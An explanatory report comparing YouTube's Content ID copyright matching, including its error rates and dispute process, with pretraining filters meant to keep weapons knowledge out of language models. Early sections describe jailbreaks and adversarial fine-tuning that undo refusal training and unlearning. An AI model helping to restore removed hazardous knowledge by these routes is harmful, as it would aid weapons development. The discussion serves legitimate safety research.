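# What automated copyright matching teaches about filtering hazardous knowledge from pretraining data

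## How content matching and pretraining filters work, and how their errors are counted

A pretraining filter removes documents, or parts of them, from the text a language model first learns from. Some AI developers use these filters to keep out material about biological, chemical and other weapons, reasoning that a model cannot explain what it never learned. Large-scale automatic filtering was already in use for other purposes long before this. YouTube began experimenting in 2006 with software that recognises copyrighted material, which led to Content ID, a system still running today. Legal scholars and uploaders have argued about its errors for years, but pretraining filters have hardly any public record of that kind. Several leading developers have mentioned that they filter for harmful content, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that none had given precise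 details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Copyright matching is therefore an obvious place to look for evidence about filtering at scale, though any comparison must account for how different the two tasks are.

### Why developers remove text before training

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in making a language model. The model processes text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. In the process, it also picks up knowledge of subjects the text covers, such as history, cooking or virology. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) puts the training text at issue in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI at trillions of words, the equivalent of a Word document of more than 3.7 billion pages. Research models use less, but still far too much to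 check by hand. The main corpus in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues held 409,935,485 documents, or about 500 billion tokens, which would take one person about 780 years to read at one document a minute without sleeping.

Most developers rely first on training the model, after pretraining, to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the model, and users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the same experiment by the research group EleutherAI, argues for filtering on the grounds that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help someone if it is ignorant of the dangerous material. The case is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them, and anyone with a copy can train it further.

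Unlearning is the other alternative. The developer trains a finished model a little more to disrupt its internal activity on hazardous text while holding its activity on ordinary text steady. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reported that a method of this type cut a 7-billion-parameter model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% on an early version of their test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it lost a good deal of its knowledge of introductory virology. The researchers also ran an automated search for jailbreaking prompts against a larger unlearned model for more than seven hours and got gibberish.

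These safeguards proved vulnerable to adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone trains a released model further to restore what the developer removed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred training steps, often fewer. Li and colleagues had raised the same objection to filtering, since users could put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning. Both objections are valid, but the methods differ in how much the attacker must supply. A little training restores knowledge that is still in the model's parameters, but if the knowledge was never there, the attacker must find the material and teach it to the model.

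### Hashes, fingerprints and classifiers

*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) separates content-removal systems that match an item against known examples from those that predict which category a new item belongs to.

Hash matching is the simplest form of matching. A program runs a file through a mathematical function to get a short code (the hash), then looks for that code in a list of hashes of known files. The lookup takes little computation even when the list is huge, and two different files almost never share a hash. With a cryptographic hash, changing the colour of a single pixel produces a completely different code. This makes cryptographic hashes ideal for checking whether someone has tampered with a software download, but nearly useless for recognising a cropped picture or the same song saved in another audio format.

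Fingerprinting deals with this by accepting approximate matches. A fingerprint is a compact signature of a recording or image that stays nearly the same when the file changes slightly, because the program computes it from features a person would see or hear, such as corners in a picture or the strength of different frequencies over a song. Similar recordings have similar fingerprints, and the operator decides how large a difference still counts as a match. In Content ID, a rights holder supplies a reference file, and the system compares its fingerprint with videos already on YouTube and with each new upload. A match produces a claim that the upload contains the rights holder's work. The rights holder can then have the video taken down or collect a share of its advertising revenue. The method can find live performances of a song as well as copies of the record.

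A looser match catches more altered copies, but it also catches more unrelated material and is easier to sabotage. Gorwa and colleagues describe how someone could doctor a banned image until its hash equals that of, say, the Coca-Cola logo. Once the doctored image is in the database, the system flags the logo.

Every kind of matching also needs a database. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, stress that a matching system can detect only material its operators have already collected, or minor alterations of it. Relying on a database also makes the system's decisions fairly easy to explain, since an operator can point to the reference file that triggered the match.

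A classifier works without a reference copy. It is a model trained on examples labelled by people or other models to score whether an item belongs to a category, such as "harmful". The operator sets a threshold, and the system removes items that score above it. A blocklist is an older and cruder tool for the same job. It is a list of words or phrases, and the system removes any document that contains one or sends it for further review. Blocklists are fast, but they ignore context, and people who know the list can avoid its terms. The two tools work well together. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of 6,178 terms to pick out suspicious documents with little computation and, in some versions of their filter, passed only those documents to a classifier.

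Copyright enforcement can use matching because copyright protects particular works, so the technical question is whether an item contains a known one. A hazard filter has to judge whether a text conveys a kind of knowledge, whoever wrote it and in whatever words. As Kyrychenko and colleagues point out, copyright covers creative expression and leaves facts and ideas free. Those facts and ideas are what a hazard filter has to find, and they may appear in a journal article, a lecture transcript or an exam question. No rights holder can supply a reference file for "how to make a virus more transmissible", so developers who want to remove the topic, rather than a list of documents, have to use classifiers or blocklists.

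Copyright matching software can identify a song correctly and still be wrong to block it. If a critic plays ten seconds of a song in a review, for example, the law may well allow the use. Matching accuracy is how often a flagged item really contains the work the system identifies. Enforcement accuracy is how often the system flags what it should and leaves the rest alone. A hazard filter has no specific work to identify, so only enforcement accuracy applies to it, and that depends on where people draw the line between dangerous and useful biology. Much of the material near that line is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

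### Precision, recall and the rarity of hazardous text

Three rates describe a filter's errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. Shenkman and colleagues advise watching precision where wrong flags have serious consequences and recall where misses do. Moving the threshold for flagging generally raises one and lowers the other.

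Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, but when the target is rare, a classifier can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. In a hypothetical corpus of 500 million documents in which 1 in 2,000 is hazardous, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 4.5%, meaning that only about 4.5% of the documents it flagged would be hazardous.

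| Hypothetical corpus | Flagged and removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 237,500 | 12,500 | 250,000 |
| Harmless documents | 4,997,500 | 494,752,500 | 499,750,000 |
| All documents | 5,235,000 | 494,765,000 | 500,000,000 |

Precision is 237,500 divided by 5,235,000, or about 4.5%. For each hazardous document the filter removes, it throws away about 21 harmless ones. The classifier itself is not especially bad; there are simply 1,999 harmless documents for every hazardous one, so even a small error rate among them swamps the true hits. In general:

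precision = (recall × hazardous share) ÷ (recall × hazardous share + false positive rate × harmless share)

The classifier in the example would need a false positive rate below 0.05%, or about one harmless document in 2,100, to reach even 50% precision at the same recall.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The hypothetical classifier classifies 99.0% of documents correctly. A filter that removed nothing would be correct for 99.95% of documents but would let through every hazardous one. Shenkman and colleagues make the same point about terrorist propaganda on social media and call figures such as "99.9% accuracy" practically meaningless.

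How much a precision of 4.5% matters depends on whom the errors harm. On a video platform, each wrong flag affects an uploader. In pretraining, nobody receives a notice, and the total loss in the example is only about 1% of the corpus. The wrongly removed documents are unlikely to be spread evenly across the corpus, though, because a biology filter will make most of its mistakes on biology. The published sample of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells", and a model trained without most pages containing such terms would miss a lot of ordinary medicine. The filter also leaves in 12,500 hazardous documents. Experiments are needed to determine whether those are enough to teach a model what the developer wanted to keep from it.

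A filter's measured error rates depend heavily on the documents used to test it. O'Brien and colleagues checked their blocklist on labelled documents, a little over a third of which contained the target knowledge. Recall was 98% and precision was 44%; precision rose to 58% when the web pages were left out of the test set. It follows from these figures that the blocklist also flagged roughly 69% of the harmless documents in the full test set. On the pretraining corpus, it flagged only 8.42% of documents. The rates differ so much because the harmless test documents included many biology papers, as well as web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, while most of the web has nothing to do with biology. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the harmless documents were. The 44% precision also does not carry over to a corpus where the target is much rarer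 than one document in three.

The threshold affects what a filter removes as much as the classifier does. O'Brien and colleagues first set the threshold at 0.0105, on a scale where 1 means certainly hazardous, so even a document with a very low score could be removed. The filter then removed about 5% of the documents in the last, higher-quality portion of the training data. With the threshold at 0.5, it removed 2.02%.

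Recall is the hardest of these rates to measure, because nobody has a list of what the filter missed. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook counted at least 1.5 million uploads of the video within 24 hours and said it had blocked about 1.2 million of them automatically, as Gorwa and colleagues recount. Those figures imply a recall of 80%, but the true figure may have been lower, because the 1.5 million can include only copies that Facebook eventually found. Developers of pretraining filters have a similar problem, because they can measure recall only on a labelled sample, which may not resemble the corpus.

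### WMDP as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

A developer can also test the model instead of examining the documents. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions published by Li and colleagues. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). The rest concern cyber attacks.

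The questions leave out the most dangerous knowledge because publishing questions about it would itself be hazardous. Academics and consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge that worried them. For biology and chemistry, two further experts checked each question for sensitive content. Researchers therefore use the term "biothreat proxy knowledge" for knowledge that is related to biological threats but judged safe to test.

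There is some evidence that accuracy on the public questions tracks hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. Both before and after, accuracy on these questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones. In their view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

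Later work has mostly focused on that second point. *SciHazard* (2026) proposes a rival benchmark and argues that WMDP tests only the recall of hazardous knowledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that specialists score just 60.5% on the biology questions and 43.3% on the chemistry questions, and notes that real attackers face open-ended problems without answer options. Developers still use WMDP, but they add caveats or other tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the chemistry questions in November 2026 but warned that differences in score do not directly establish differences in operational ability, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses WMDP alongside harder biology tests.

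A model can also get answers right without the knowledge, which is a more awkward problem for judging a filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. When they showed three language models the answer options without the questions, each got at least half right, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the total. A filtered model could therefore score well above 25% while knowing very little, and the researchers dropped those 405 questions from one of their main tests. A lower score can also mislead, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that it does not demonstrate complete or robust removal of a hazardous capability.

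Researchers also use WMDP to build filters. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers labelled as containing biothreat proxy knowledge, including papers that the question writers drew on. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist terms and much of their classifier's training data from this collection, then used WMDP questions to test the filtered models' knowledge. They had expert-labelled examples of what they wanted to filter from the start, which a developer working on a less studied hazard would not have.

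## How accurately YouTube's Content ID identifies and claims music

Content ID recognises music very well, but it is much less reliable at claiming the recordings it should claim and leaving the others alone.

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos to YouTube. In a 2025 abstract, they reported that it claimed 45% of the uploads it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. They also found that it served major record labels better than independent ones and failed to follow differences in copyright between regions. They attributed most of this to YouTube's rules on who may use the system. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, gives the details, but it is a July 2026 draft marked as preliminary, so the more detailed figures may change before publication.

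### From reference file to claim

A song in a video usually involves two copyrights. One covers the composition and typically belongs to the composer or a music publisher. The other covers a particular recording and typically belongs to a record label. Anyone may record a Bach suite, since Bach died in 1750, but a label can still own the new recording.

A rights holder that supplies a reference file also states which rights it owns, in which countries, and what YouTube should do about matching videos. YouTube relies on these statements and does not require an expiry date for the copyright, so claims can continue after the copyright expires unless the rights holder updates the entry.

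According to Arnórsson and colleagues, who rely partly on a patent by Google employees, Content ID first checks each upload for a matching recording. If it finds none, it compares a second fingerprint, computed from the melody, which can detect a cover version or a new performance. One upload can receive several claims, because the database may hold separate entries for the same music. For example, a label might claim the recording while a publisher claims the composition.

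Even the melody match starts from a recording, since nobody can upload a composition on its own. An audience member raised this when Bechtold presented the work at a conference in August 2025. According to notes on the talk in *IPSC* (Tushnet, 2025), Bechtold accepted the point and left open whether fingerprinting can recover the underlying composition.

When Content ID finds a match, it applies the option the rights holder chose in advance: monetise the video by taking advertising revenue from it, block it in some or all countries, or track how many people watch it. According to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, Content ID automatically made just over a billion claims in the second half of 2023, while rights holders made 3.7 million by hand. By 2025 the total had reached about 2.5 billion claims a year. Most rights holders choose to monetise. In the preliminary results, they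 monetised 94.9% of the claims on contemporary music and blocked 5.0%.

That preference makes Content ID hard to study from outside. Gray and Suzor (2020) took a random sample of 76.7 million YouTube videos and checked about 13 million of them to see which had disappeared and what reason YouTube gave. They could measure how often Content ID blocked videos, but not whether the blocks were correct. They also could not detect the far more common claims that leave a video online and redirect its revenue.

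### How the audit worked

Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 15,740 blank-screen videos set to music whose copyright status they had already established. They kept every video private so that no rights holder could come across one by chance. They then intercepted the data that YouTube's servers sent to their account pages, and from it they learned who had made each claim, which right it concerned and where it applied. They could also see whether Content ID had processed a video, which let them distinguish videos that had passed the check from those still waiting for it.

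They used three samples:

- **Protected recordings:** 4,000 tracks from all genres, as 30-second previews from Spotify. The researchers drew them from a pool of 907,473 tracks and balanced them by popularity. Content ID should have claimed all of these if every owner wanted to enforce its rights.
- **Classical recordings that nobody should claim:** 790 recordings of compositions from 1521 to 1921, all long out of copyright. The performers or publishers had released the recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them on certain conditions. The recordings may still be under copyright, but YouTube's own policy rules out Content ID claims on material licensed in this way.
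- **Compositions with different status in Europe and the United States:** 630 works by 22 composers, all still under copyright in the European Union but only some of them in the United States.

The audit did not test fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses, such as quotation in a review. Its videos played music over a blank screen and contained no review or parody. The figures therefore do not measure how often Content ID wrongly claims videos that qualify as fair use, which would be a further source of error.

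The first two samples gave these preliminary results:

| Sample | Uploads | Uploads claimed | Claims that named the right work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Protected recordings | 4,000 | 2,186 (54.7%) | 2,141 of 2,186 (97.9%) |
| Classical recordings that nobody should claim | 790 | 359 (45.4%) | 386 of 417 (92.6%) |

The last column shows matching accuracy, and the column before it shows enforcement accuracy. A perfect system would have claimed every upload in the first row (assuming the owners wanted them claimed) and none in the second. The actual claim rates differ by only nine percentage points.

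The researchers measured matching accuracy from the labels on the claims, because YouTube does not release the reference files behind them. For the protected recordings, a program compared titles and artists and confirmed 1,989 of the 2,186 claims. A language model, GPT-5.4, checked the remaining 197 and rejected 45 of them. This method can make a correct match look wrong if the rights holder mislabelled the reference file, and the language model could accept a different recording of the same song. Neither problem is likely to change the overall result for this sample much, since the program confirmed 91% of the claims from titles and artists alone.

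### Why so many protected recordings went unclaimed

Content ID made no claim on 1,814 of the 4,000 protected recordings. Outside observers can't tell whether the software failed to recognise them or had no usable reference file to compare them with.

Arnórsson and colleagues estimate how much of the gap poor recognition could explain. They take the share of uploads that received a correct claim and divide it by the share that the software ought to recognise when it has a reference file:

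adjusted claim rate = (share of uploads claimed × share of those claims naming the right work) ÷ share the software can recognise

They could not measure the last term, so they took it from a 2007 study in which Google engineers tested a similar music-recognition algorithm. That study suggests recognition rates of about 90% for degraded ten-second snippets and 99.7% for full tracks. With these rates, the adjusted claim rate is between 53.7% and 59.5%. Even if the software had missed one recording in ten, more than 40% of the recordings it could recognise would still have gone without a correct claim.

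An estimate that depends on a 2007 study is not very strong evidence by itself, and the difference between labels is more convincing. At average popularity, tracks from the three major record companies and their subsidiaries drew a claim about 90% of the time, compared with about 58% for independent tracks. The same software checked both groups, so if weak recognition were the main problem, it should have lowered the claim rate for the major labels' tracks too.

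Popularity also mattered much more for the independents. From the least to the most popular track on Spotify's scale, the chance of a claim rose by about 67 percentage points for independent tracks and about 25 for major-label tracks. This is consistent with major labels registering nearly everything they own and independents registering mostly what sells. The comparison controls for popularity and the country where a recording was registered, but not genre, so some of the gap could come from kinds of music that are harder to fingerprint.

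YouTube gives direct access to Content ID only to copyright owners with complex needs and a large body of material that people often upload. Only 7,626 organisations and individuals had access in the 2025 reporting period, and 4,454 of them used it. Owners without access can ask YouTube to remove a particular video, but they can't have the system scan for matches and collect the revenue. Small labels and independent artists can get in through a distributor, and the four distributors compared here keep 20% to 30% of the Content ID revenue they collect. One of them also charges $4.95 a year for each single, so an artist would lose money by enrolling a song that earns less than that on YouTube.

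The artist may also not mind the reuse, or may never have heard of Content ID. The audit can detect a missing claim but not the reason for it, and an owner's choice to leave a song alone is hardly an error by the system. At the talk, Tushnet raised the possibility that some of the apparently small labels might be fronts for music that Spotify owns and uses to fill playlists, in which case the owner would have little reason to pursue copies on YouTube. The 2025 abstract attributes the imbalance primarily to YouTube's access policies. The later draft is more cautious and describes a mixture of exclusion, cost, ignorance and choice in unknown proportions. The evidence supports nothing more specific about those causes, but it does support the narrower conclusion that most of the missing claims come from gaps in the database rather than from poor recognition.

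### Why classical recordings drew claims they should not have

The 790 classical recordings came from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, from a pianist who had given away her recordings of Bach, and from a musician who produces piano performances with notation software. Content ID claimed 359 of them, some more than once, for a total of 417 claims.

Content ID named the right composition in 386 of the 417 claims (92.6%), which the researchers take as a sign that the matching works and the rights data are at fault. This is only partly convincing, because the system named the wrong recording every time. It might, for instance, identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by someone else. Of the 417 claims, 295 came from the recording match, which is meant to identify a particular recording. Counting a claim as correct when the piece is right is a reasonable test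 of whether the software can recognise a Bach suite, but a label's right covers only its own performance.

Google acknowledges the risk of matching works that are merely similar. Two careful performances of the same sonata are about as similar as different recordings get, and here the recording match apparently failed to distinguish them. Some of the claims could instead have arisen because someone registered a copy of one of the free recordings under a different performer's name. The researchers cannot rule this out without hearing the reference files.

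Their explanation fits the other 122 claims much better. These came from the melody match and asserted rights in compositions that were all out of copyright, so they were wrong no matter how well the software recognised the tune. The researchers also checked the composition details that rights holders had entered for these claims. In 78 cases, the details described a different work from the one named in the entry's title. One claim listed a piece by Joseph Haydn as the work of Béla Bartók, who was born 72 years after Haydn died. Some of these entries may be careless and others dishonest, and YouTube relies largely on its dispute process to deal with them.

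The 45.4% figure is a false positive rate, not the share of Content ID's claims that are wrong, and it was measured on music that is especially easy to confuse. The database is likely to contain many commercial recordings of the same famous pieces, while a home video with birdsong on the soundtrack has no such close matches. The biology papers in the Deep Ignorance blocklist test raised the same difficulty.

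Precision also depends on how much of the music on YouTube is open to legitimate claims. If 95% of uploads with music were, and the audit's two rates held for all uploads with music, about 96% of the claimed uploads would deserve a claim. If only half were, the figure would fall to 55%. The audit does not show which share is closer to the truth, and the classical sample was not meant to represent ordinary uploads.

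### Claims that ignore national differences in copyright

The third sample tested the rights data more directly. In the European Union, copyright in a composition lasts until 70 years after the composer's death. In the United States, the term for older works generally runs for 95 years from publication, with many complications. All of Dmitri Shostakovich's music is under copyright in the European Union until 2045. In the United States, his first symphony, published in 1927, is free to use, but his fifth, published in 1939, is still under copyright. Content ID can limit a claim to particular countries, so a correct claim on the first symphony would cover the European Union but not the United States.

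Content ID normally looks for a composition only after it has failed to find a recording, so the researchers filtered and shifted the sound of each recording, up to six times, to make the recording match fail. Of the 4,707 recordings they processed, 1,820 eventually drew a claim on the composition. They then kept the claims that referred to the right piece, provided they could determine that piece's American copyright status.

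Of 641 claims on works out of copyright in the United States, 315 (49.1%) still applied there. The share was not much higher for works still under US copyright, at 62.0%. Among works by the same composer, the difference shrank to between six and nine percentage points, probably because rights holders choose countries for a composer's whole catalogue without checking each piece. The 38% of claims on works under US copyright that left out the United States need not be mistakes, since a different publisher may hold the American rights.

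These percentages describe claims, and the sample left out works that drew no composition claim, so they do not show that half of all such music on YouTube is wrongly claimed. The estimate has also changed. Tushnet's notes from 2025 record that YouTube flagged works worldwide in 60% of cases, even when the works were free to use in the United States.

Still, this is the best evidence that rights data cause errors on their own. The researchers had already discarded claims that named the wrong composition, so poor recognition cannot explain the remaining claims. The correct information was also available. They determined American copyright status in three ways, using publication dates, notes from an online library of musical scores, and GPT-5 with web search. The methods agreed on 601 of the 626 compositions that at least two of them could classify. The GPT-5 check cost less than 50 cents per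 composition. It cannot replace a copyright lawyer, but it would catch many claims that currently go through on the rights holder's word.

The draft offers a simple economic model of why YouTube might not check the data. When someone wrongly claims a piece that is free to use, the uploader's share of the advertising revenue goes to the claimant, and YouTube still takes its own share. YouTube has to deal with complaints and some damage to its reputation, but it does not bear the full cost to uploaders and viewers, so it has too little reason to check. Because the model assumes that matching is accurate, it can explain why bad data would persist, but it cannot show that bad data rather than bad matching causes the errors. Asked at the talk whether YouTube could do more, Bechtold suggested that this might cost too much, and that the present arrangement might be what YouTube and the large rights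 holders had settled into over two decades.

Opening Content ID to everyone would help small labels whose music now goes unclaimed, but it would also let in more people with bad data or no rights. One option in the draft is to let smaller rights holders search YouTube for copies of their work, but require stronger proof of ownership before anyone can block a video or take its revenue.

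## Disputes, appeals and false claims on YouTube

YouTube does little to verify the rights data behind a claim, so it depends on uploaders to object after the claim is made. Uploaders rarely object, but they win about two-thirds of the time when they do. YouTube takes the small number of objections as a sign that Content ID is accurate, while critics say the process scares people off. Pretraining filters don't get even these few objections, because nobody tells authors that a filter has removed their text.

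### How an uploader challenges a claim

The uploader first files a dispute, giving a reason such as a licence, fair use or a mistaken match. The dispute goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to respond, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. The claimant can release the claim, reinstate it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the claimant does nothing, the claim expires. YouTube leaves the decision to the claimant because it does not know who has licensed what and says it cannot determine whether a use is fair.

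An uploader who loses the dispute can appeal, although some must first complete a one-time verification (YouTube, *Appeal a Content ID claim*). The appeal also goes to the claimant, who has seven days to respond (30 until September 2022). At the dispute stage the claimant could simply reinstate the claim, but now they must either let it go or file a copyright removal request, a legal notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a strike. An uploader who gets three strikes within 90 days loses the account and all its videos. When a claim blocks a video, the uploader may be able to skip the dispute and start with an appeal, which is quicker but could lead to a strike sooner.

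After a removal, the uploader can file a counter notification, a legal request to restore the video. The uploader must give contact details and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. YouTube then checks that the notification is complete and that it explains the uploader's right to use the material. Google reports that YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of the counter notifications it received across its removal tools in the second half of 2023. Once YouTube forwards one, the claimant has ten business days to show that they have started legal action, or YouTube restores the video. A court is the first independent body in the process that can decide who is right.

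The timing of a dispute also affects who gets the money. YouTube holds a video's advertising revenue during a dispute and pays it to whoever wins. However, YouTube's *Monetisation during Content ID disputes* explains that the uploader must dispute within five days of the claim to protect all of it. After that, YouTube releases the held revenue to the claimant, and a later dispute protects only what the video earns after the dispute is filed. An uploader who disputes late could therefore win and still lose most of the income if the video made most of its money in the first week.

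Google's figures for the second half of 2023 follow claims through every stage:

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Disputes won by the uploader | 2,775,188 | 66.39% of disputes |
| Failed disputes taken to appeal | 84,665 | 6.03% of failed disputes |
| Blocking claims taken straight to appeal | 94,343 | 0.01% of claims |
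| All appeals | 179,008 | |
| Appeals won by the uploader | 97,175 | 54.29% of appeals |
| Failed appeals that ended in removal | 13,486 | 16.48% of failed appeals |
| Counter notifications after those removals | 2,996 | 22.22% of removals |

Fewer than 1% of the counter notifications led to a lawsuit, so fewer than 30 of the just over a billion claims reached a court by this route.

The totals have since grown, but the proportions are similar. YouTube counted 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%) and won 67.42% of the disputes. Arnórsson and colleagues cite rounded versions of the same totals from YouTube's own report. The success rate for appeals rose to 75%.

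### What a low dispute rate can tell us

Google treats low dispute rates as evidence of accuracy, most clearly when it compares automatic claims with those that rights holders make by hand. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42% of automatic claims and 0.97% of manual ones, a difference that Google credits to years of tuning its software. Fear of the dispute process can't easily explain the gap, because uploaders face the same process in both cases. But rights holders make manual claims on videos that the software missed, and some of those videos use the copyrighted material only briefly. Someone who used two seconds of a film has a better fair use argument than someone who used a whole song, and so has more reason to dispute the claim.

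The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, rejected the inference when YouTube published its first figures in 2021. It said that a dispute can lead to a removal request, a removal request to a strike, and enough strikes to the loss of a channel that the creator relies on for income. One music reviewer accepted every claim rather than spend months fighting, and lost most or all of the direct income from the videos.

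Even lawyers have found the process hard to follow. In 2020, New York University's law school posted a panel discussion on how experts judge musical similarity in copyright cases. The panel had played excerpts of the songs in question, and Content ID flagged the video. The school's specialists were sure the use was lawful, but according to an EFF white paper, they couldn't work out whether they would lose the channel if their challenge failed. They held off on disputing the claims while they waited for an answer. None came, and the claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

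These accounts make deterrence plausible, but they don't show how common it is. EFF's white paper draws on long-standing creators with large audiences, who rely on other people's material for reviews and video essays and have a lot to lose. Many other uploaders may not care about a claim. Most claims only redirect a video's advertising revenue, so an uploader who was earning nothing from the video loses no income.

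Uploaders' reactions when YouTube removes a video give some support for this. Two of YouTube's other tools, the Enterprise Webform and the Copyright Match Tool, help rights holders find copies and request their removal. In the second half of 2023, YouTube judged none of the Enterprise Webform requests and about 1% of the Copyright Match Tool requests to be abusive. Uploaders still filed counter notifications against 1.5% of the Enterprise Webform removals and 1.8% of the Copyright Match Tool removals. That is around four times the rate at which they disputed Content ID claims, even though filing a counter notification is more daunting. The videos may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that how often uploaders object depends heavily on what they stand to lose.

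The later stages of the process are also consistent with deterrence. About 94% of failed disputes never went to appeal, even though more than half of all appeals succeeded. That success rate may not apply to uploaders who have already lost a dispute, because most appeals in the period came from uploaders who had skipped the dispute stage. Of the failed appeals, 83.5% ended with the uploader cancelling the appeal or deleting the video. Claimants can schedule a removal seven days ahead, and an uploader who backs down before then avoids the strike. Presumably some of these uploaders gave up a good case out of fear and others realised their case was bad.

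Uploaders can also win disputes over valid claims, because they win if the claimant doesn't reply. In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real* (2021), the Kluwer Copyright Blog counted every win as an unjustified action by Content ID. YouTube's first report showed that uploaders had won 60% of 3.7 million disputes, which gave at least 2.2 million unjustified actions in six months. The blog expected the real number to be much higher, since few people complain. But Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 disputed claims in which the rights holders released eight and let the other 21 expire. A company might let a valid claim expire because the video earns too little to justify the staff time. Claimants also decide whether to reject disputes over their own claims, so some of the failed disputes must have concerned wrong claims. The success rate can't serve as an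 error rate, because it could be too high or too low.

The audit's claim rates offer a better test of whether few disputes imply few errors. They were 54.65% for protected recordings and 45.44% for non-claimable ones, meaning those that nobody could legitimately claim. Suppose those rates held for all uploads with music, and 1% of these uploads were non-claimable. Out of 100,000 uploads, Content ID would wrongly claim about 454 of the 1,000 non-claimable ones and rightly claim about 54,100 of the other 99,000. Only 0.8% of the claimed uploads would have been claimed wrongly. If 10% of uploads were non-claimable, the figure would be 8.5%.

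The table applies these percentages to the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025, as if every claim concerned music and each upload received at most one claim. It compares the results with the roughly 8.7 million disputes that uploaders won that year. This comparison generously counts every win as the correction of a wrong claim.

| Share of uploads that are non-claimable | Share of claimed uploads that are wrong | Wrong claims in a year | Share of wrong claims corrected by disputes |
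|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.8% | 21 million | 42% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 105 million | 8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 212 million | 4% |

In the first row, more than 99% of claims are right, yet an uploader with non-claimable music still has a 45% chance of receiving a claim. The share of wrong claims is low because so little of the music is non-claimable, so we can infer almost nothing from that share about how well the system treats the people who upload such music. Disputes could have corrected every wrong claim only if about 0.4% of uploads were non-claimable.

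The classical recordings were an especially hard test, which probably makes the calculation overstate the problem. If Content ID claimed only 5% of ordinary non-claimable uploads, and such uploads made up 10% of the total, about 1% of claimed uploads would be wrong. But the audit did not test fair use, which makes the calculation understate the problem. The dispute rate alone can't show whether the result is too high or too low overall. Finding out would require estimating how much uploaded music is non-claimable and how often Content ID claims it, ideally from a random sample of real uploads.

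### One bad reference file, thousands of claims

Content ID compares each reference file with every upload, and Google warns that one invalid file can affect thousands of videos. The usual cause is a rights holder submitting something it does not own exclusively. For example, a talk show might submit a whole episode that includes a clip from a film a guest was promoting. Content ID may then claim the filmmaker's own upload of the film. Nature sounds cause similar problems. Vice's *NASA's Mars Rover Crashed Into a DMCA Takedown* describes a case in which a media company claimed the birdsong soundtrack of a video about foraging for salad.

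Vice's main story was about a 13-minute excerpt of NASA's broadcast of the Curiosity rover landing on Mars, which the agency posted on YouTube in August 2012. The footage is in the public domain, but the news company Scripps had uploaded a clip of the same broadcast and claimed it as its own. Scripps's claim blocked NASA's video about an hour after the landing. YouTube restored it within hours, and Scripps apologised for what it called a mistake. A NASA official said such claims affected the agency's channel about once a month. Google still uses the case as a warning and adds that the claims also affected other news channels and creators who had used the footage.

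YouTube uses automated systems and human reviewers to find bad reference files. It asks the rights holder to check a suspicious file, and if the rights holder doesn't answer, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that came from it. This can correct thousands of errors at once, including those that nobody disputed. The process works best when the file looks odd, as birdsong or widely shared news footage might. A clean recording of a real song raises less suspicion, even if the person who supplied it has no right to it.

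### The MediaMuv fraud

Two men in Arizona, Webster Batista Fernandez and Jose Teran, used such recordings to collect about $23.4 million in royalties. Batista described the method in his *Plea Agreement* (2022) with the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona. In 2016 he noticed that nobody was collecting money from some recordings on the internet, so he uploaded them to YouTube and declared himself the owner. In February 2017 he wrote to YouTube under another person's name. He said MediaMuv, a company he and Teran had set up, owned more than 50,000 songs, and he asked for access to the system rights holders use to manage their claims.

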